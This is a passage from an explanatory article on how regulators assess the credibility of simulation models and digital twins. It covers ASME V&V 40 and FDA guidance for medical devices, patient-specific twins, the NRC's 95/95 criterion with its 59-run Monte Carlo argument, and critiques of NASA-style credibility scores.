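3. **Assess the model risk.** This combines the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. If the manufacturer also bends real samples of the new plate, the tests may expose a wrong prediction. If the simulation replaces those tests, the risk is higher.
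4. **Set credibility goals.** The manufacturer decides how rigorous the evidence must be for each of 13 factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists. They include mistakes in the code, grid error, errors by the user, the choice of test samples, and the agreement between predictions and measurements.
5. **Collect the evidence and judge whether it is adequate.** The manufacturer also has to show that the validation tests are relevant to the context of use. Tests on straight plates, for instance, would be weak evidence for a curved one.

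Even with the same model and equations, the second context would need more evidence because the new shapes differ more from those already tested. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* describes V&V 40 as a way to decide how rigorous the tests need to be, building on established methods. The standard does not explain how to carry them out.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends using V&V 40. Its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), gives manufacturers a risk-based framework for models built on physics or known mechanisms. The guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. Many twins combine a physics model with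 learned components, so their developers may need to follow more than one set of guidance.

ASME has since published a worked example, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shinbone. The example's model identifies which size of tray is likely to be weakest, so the manufacturer can test that size for fatigue in the laboratory. The physical test limits the model's influence because it shows whether the chosen tray survives. But if the model identifies the wrong size, a weaker tray could reach patients without being tested.

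### Patient twins

A rib plate's design stays the same after approval, whereas a patient's twin changes with each scan. *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta* notes that regulators classify such twins as software that is itself a medical device, so developers need to have their predictive accuracy certified. In their 2025 survey, Sel and colleagues explain why this is difficult:

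- A successful validation of one version of a twin does not guarantee that the next version is safe or effective, and there is no agreed interval for repeating the tests.
- Ordinary clinical trials compare groups of patients, but a twin makes a claim about one person, for whom there is no control group.
- There is no standard way to carry out and report VVUQ for twins.
- The FDA's traditional framework for devices is not fully suitable, and its guidance on simulation does not fully address models that need continual updates.

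Sel and colleagues suggest "N-of-1" trials, which alternate treatments in random order within a single patient. This could work for a blood-pressure drug whose effects soon wear off, but not for the radiotherapy twin described earlier, because the tumour does not return to its original state between treatments.

They also point out that the acceptable uncertainty depends on how well the existing treatment works. If most patients do badly under standard care, a doctor may reasonably act on a forecast that would be too uncertain for a disease with a reliable cure. A risk assessment that covers only the harm from a wrong prediction leaves out the harm from ignoring a useful one.

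The FDA has already cleared some patient-specific models. Sel and colleagues cite HeartFlow, which builds a model of a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan, and they credit its clearance partly to VVUQ. This is good evidence that a regulator will accept a model of one person's body. But each HeartFlow model is built from a single scan, so the FDA did not have to decide how to approve a model that keeps changing.

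Methods also differ in how mature their uncertainty quantification is. In their review of cardiovascular twins, Lwele and Chikweto rate no approach higher than "moderate" on this measure. They rate detailed electromechanical heart models "low", the same as deep learning, so a model based on physics does not necessarily give good error estimates. Yet they rate deep learning as moderately ready for clinical use. These ratings are qualitative judgements, but they suggest that a method can approach clinical use before its error estimates are mature.

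### Testing a twin between treatments

Some treatments make it possible to test a twin on the patient it models. In radiopharmaceutical therapy, a drug carries radioactive atoms to a tumour, usually over several treatment cycles. Doctors want to know the radiation dose that the tumour and healthy organs will absorb, which depends on how the drug moves through that patient's body. *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ) of Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Models* (Zaid, Hardiansyah and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to check models of this movement.

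They set out a ten-step workflow, from checking that the equations conserve mass to comparing the uncertainty in the predicted dose with clinical limits. For a twin, they propose fitting the model to scans from the first cycle and then predicting the drug's movement and the absorbed doses in the second. If the measured values fall within the prediction intervals, the twin has passed a test on data that weren't used to fit it. The new data can then improve the model before the third cycle.

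This works like checking an engine twin's forecast before each update, but provides far less data. A patient who receives four cycles offers only three such tests. Even if all three doses to an organ fell within their intervals, and the tests were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that the intervals have at least 37% coverage. Results from many patients would give a better estimate of the method's general reliability, but not of its reliability for one unusual patient.

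Zaid and colleagues also use "internal validation" to mean checking how well a model fits the data used to develop it. This check is part of calibration under the definition used for engineering models. A doctor who hears that a model has "passed internal validation" should therefore ask how it performed on new data.

The pharmaceutical industry already widely accepts similar models of ordinary drugs, and American and European regulators have issued guidance on them. Zaid and colleagues report that regulators have yet to define comparable standards for radiopharmaceuticals, although the mathematics is much the same. A method's acceptance in one branch of medicine therefore does not determine what evidence another will require.

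### Nuclear power: from prescribed caution to best estimates

US nuclear regulators express their requirement as a probability. The best-known case is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling system has to stop the fuel from overheating. Under a federal rule from 1974, the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

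At first, plant owners had to use prescribed, deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they had to assume that the fuel's radioactive decay would release 20% more heat than the standard values of the time. This made reviews predictable, but the results didn't forecast what would happen or show how large the real safety margin was. Pessimism about one part of an accident can also distort the predicted sequence of later events, so that operators prepare for the wrong sequence.

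After years of experiments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the rule in 1988. Owners could now use a realistic model if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. In its 1989 guidance, the NRC accepted 95% as high enough. Owners could still use the older method.

Analysts often use the 95/95 criterion, which requires them to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes are below the limit. The confidence requirement allows for the limited number of computer runs.

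### Why 59 runs are enough

Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible outcomes stay below. Analysts don't know T, but they can find an upper bound for it from a Monte Carlo simulation with N runs. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a result below T, so the chance that every run does so is

0.95ᴺ

The chance that every result falls below T is 5.1% with 58 runs and 4.8% with 59. So 59 runs give a better than 95% chance that the highest result is at or above T. If that result is below the limit, the model has met the 95/95 criterion.

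The number of uncertain inputs and the shape of the distribution make no difference, so the method suits slow programs with dozens of inputs. The number of runs does depend on how rare a failure has to be:

| Share of outcomes that must be acceptable | Runs needed, all acceptable, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

With a forecast of 572 °C and a standard deviation of 15 °C, 95% of outcomes for the casing are below 597 °C, so it meets the 95% requirement for its 600 °C limit. But a set of 59 runs has only a 16% chance of passing the test, because a single run above 600 °C fails it. The highest of 59 results is usually well above T, and in half of all sets it would exceed 606 °C. With more runs, analysts can get the same guarantee from a result that is usually closer to T, such as the second-highest of 93.

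Even if the casing passed, the operator should still shut the engine down under the 1% rule, because the casing has a 3.1% risk of overheating. A reactor limit that 5% of outcomes may exceed is stricter than it sounds, because the 5% applies only if the pipe has already broken. If such a break had a 1 in 100,000 chance in a given year, the chance of a break that also exceeded the limit would be at most 1 in 2 million that year, whereas the casing faces its risk on every hot flight.

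The 59-run rule accounts only for chance in the choice of inputs. If the model leaves out a leak, or an input's distribution is too narrow, all 59 results may be too low. Analysts also have to set the number of runs in advance. If they discard an unwelcome set and run another, the chance that at least one set misses T rises from 4.8% to 9.5%.

### Models that update themselves

The NRC has sponsored research at national laboratories into digital twins and how its rules might apply to them. This research identifies problems to solve but does not set a standard for accepting a twin. The 1988 rule, however, shows how a regulator can supervise a model that changes. Plant owners have to estimate how every change to the model or error in it affects the calculated cladding temperature, and report the effect at least once a year. If the effects add up to more than 50 °F (28 °C), they have to report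 within 30 days.

The rule adds the absolute sizes of the changes, which prevents large errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it would work badly for a digital twin. If each recalibration moved the forecast by 0.5 °C, up one day and down the next, the total would pass 28 °C after 57 updates, even though the forecast would be only 0.5 °C from where it started.

NASA's approach would create a similar burden. Its handbook says someone must evaluate, justify and authorise changes to a model after its release, and its standard recommends a new version number for each update, including parameter changes. An engine twin that recalibrates after every flight could need thousands of authorisations. A project could avoid this by approving the updating method, with limits on how much it may change each parameter, and individually reviewing only the updates that exceed those limits.

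The FDA already allows something similar for AI-enabled devices. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and the tests that each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. This partly answers Sel and colleagues' concern about updates, but only for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. It also requires a reliable release test, which is difficult to get when the test data come from one patient.

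| | NASA | US medical devices | US nuclear accident analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers scrutiny | the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | use of a model in a submission, with rigour set by model risk | a safety analysis that the licence requires |
| How uncertainty is stated | a number, a description or a statement that there is no estimate, beside the scores | in the form that suits the context of use | often as a 95/95 bound, or through prescribed pessimistic assumptions |
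| Who accepts the model | the project and an independently funded technical authority | the FDA | the NRC |
| Models that update themselves | changes after release need authorisation | simulation guidance does not fully cover them; AI-enabled devices can have a plan for future changes | owners estimate and report the effect of each change |

The nuclear requirement is the easiest to check, because a result either meets 95/95 or does not. It works partly because regulators and researchers have studied the same few accidents for decades. NASA and the FDA deal with a much wider range of models, and a single probability would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Their flexible requirements leave more to reviewers' judgement, so two teams could reasonably set different requirements for similar models.

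### Do credibility scores measure the right thing?

Barna Szabó and Ricardo Actis, who specialise in the finite element method, object that credibility scores grade the process behind a model and do not measure its error. A team can carry out every recommended activity, document it well and still have a model too inaccurate for the decision it supports.

NASA's validation scale can give the same score to models with very different errors. Suppose one casing model has an error of −2 ± 3 °C on the rig and another has an error of −12 ± 10 °C. Both can score 2 if they meet the project's criterion, which allows an underestimate of up to 25 °C, but an operator with a margin of 28 °C would much prefer the first model.

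Better measurements can even lower a score. Under the standard, a favourable comparison requires at least some overlap between the uncertainty intervals of the model and the measurement. Narrow intervals are less likely to overlap, so a more precise thermometer on the rig could lower the casing model's score below 2, even though the operator would then know more about the model's error.

NASA requires analysts to report the scores alongside the best estimate and a statement of its uncertainty. The scores help a manager judge how far to trust that statement, and NASA does not present them as a measure of error. In the falling basketball example, the predicted time was wrong by far more than its stated uncertainty. A manager could have learned from a low validation score that nobody had compared the model with a real basketball.

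This defence is convincing only if the uncertainty statement contains a number. NASA also accepts a description in words, or a clear admission that no estimate is available. Such an admission is better than false precision, and sometimes it is all that analysts can honestly offer. But a report can then comply fully with the standard and still leave a manager unable to judge whether a 28 °C margin is enough. A project can prevent this by setting a maximum acceptable error for the quantity of interest, as well as a minimum score for each factor, in the acceptance criteria that NASA already requires it to record.
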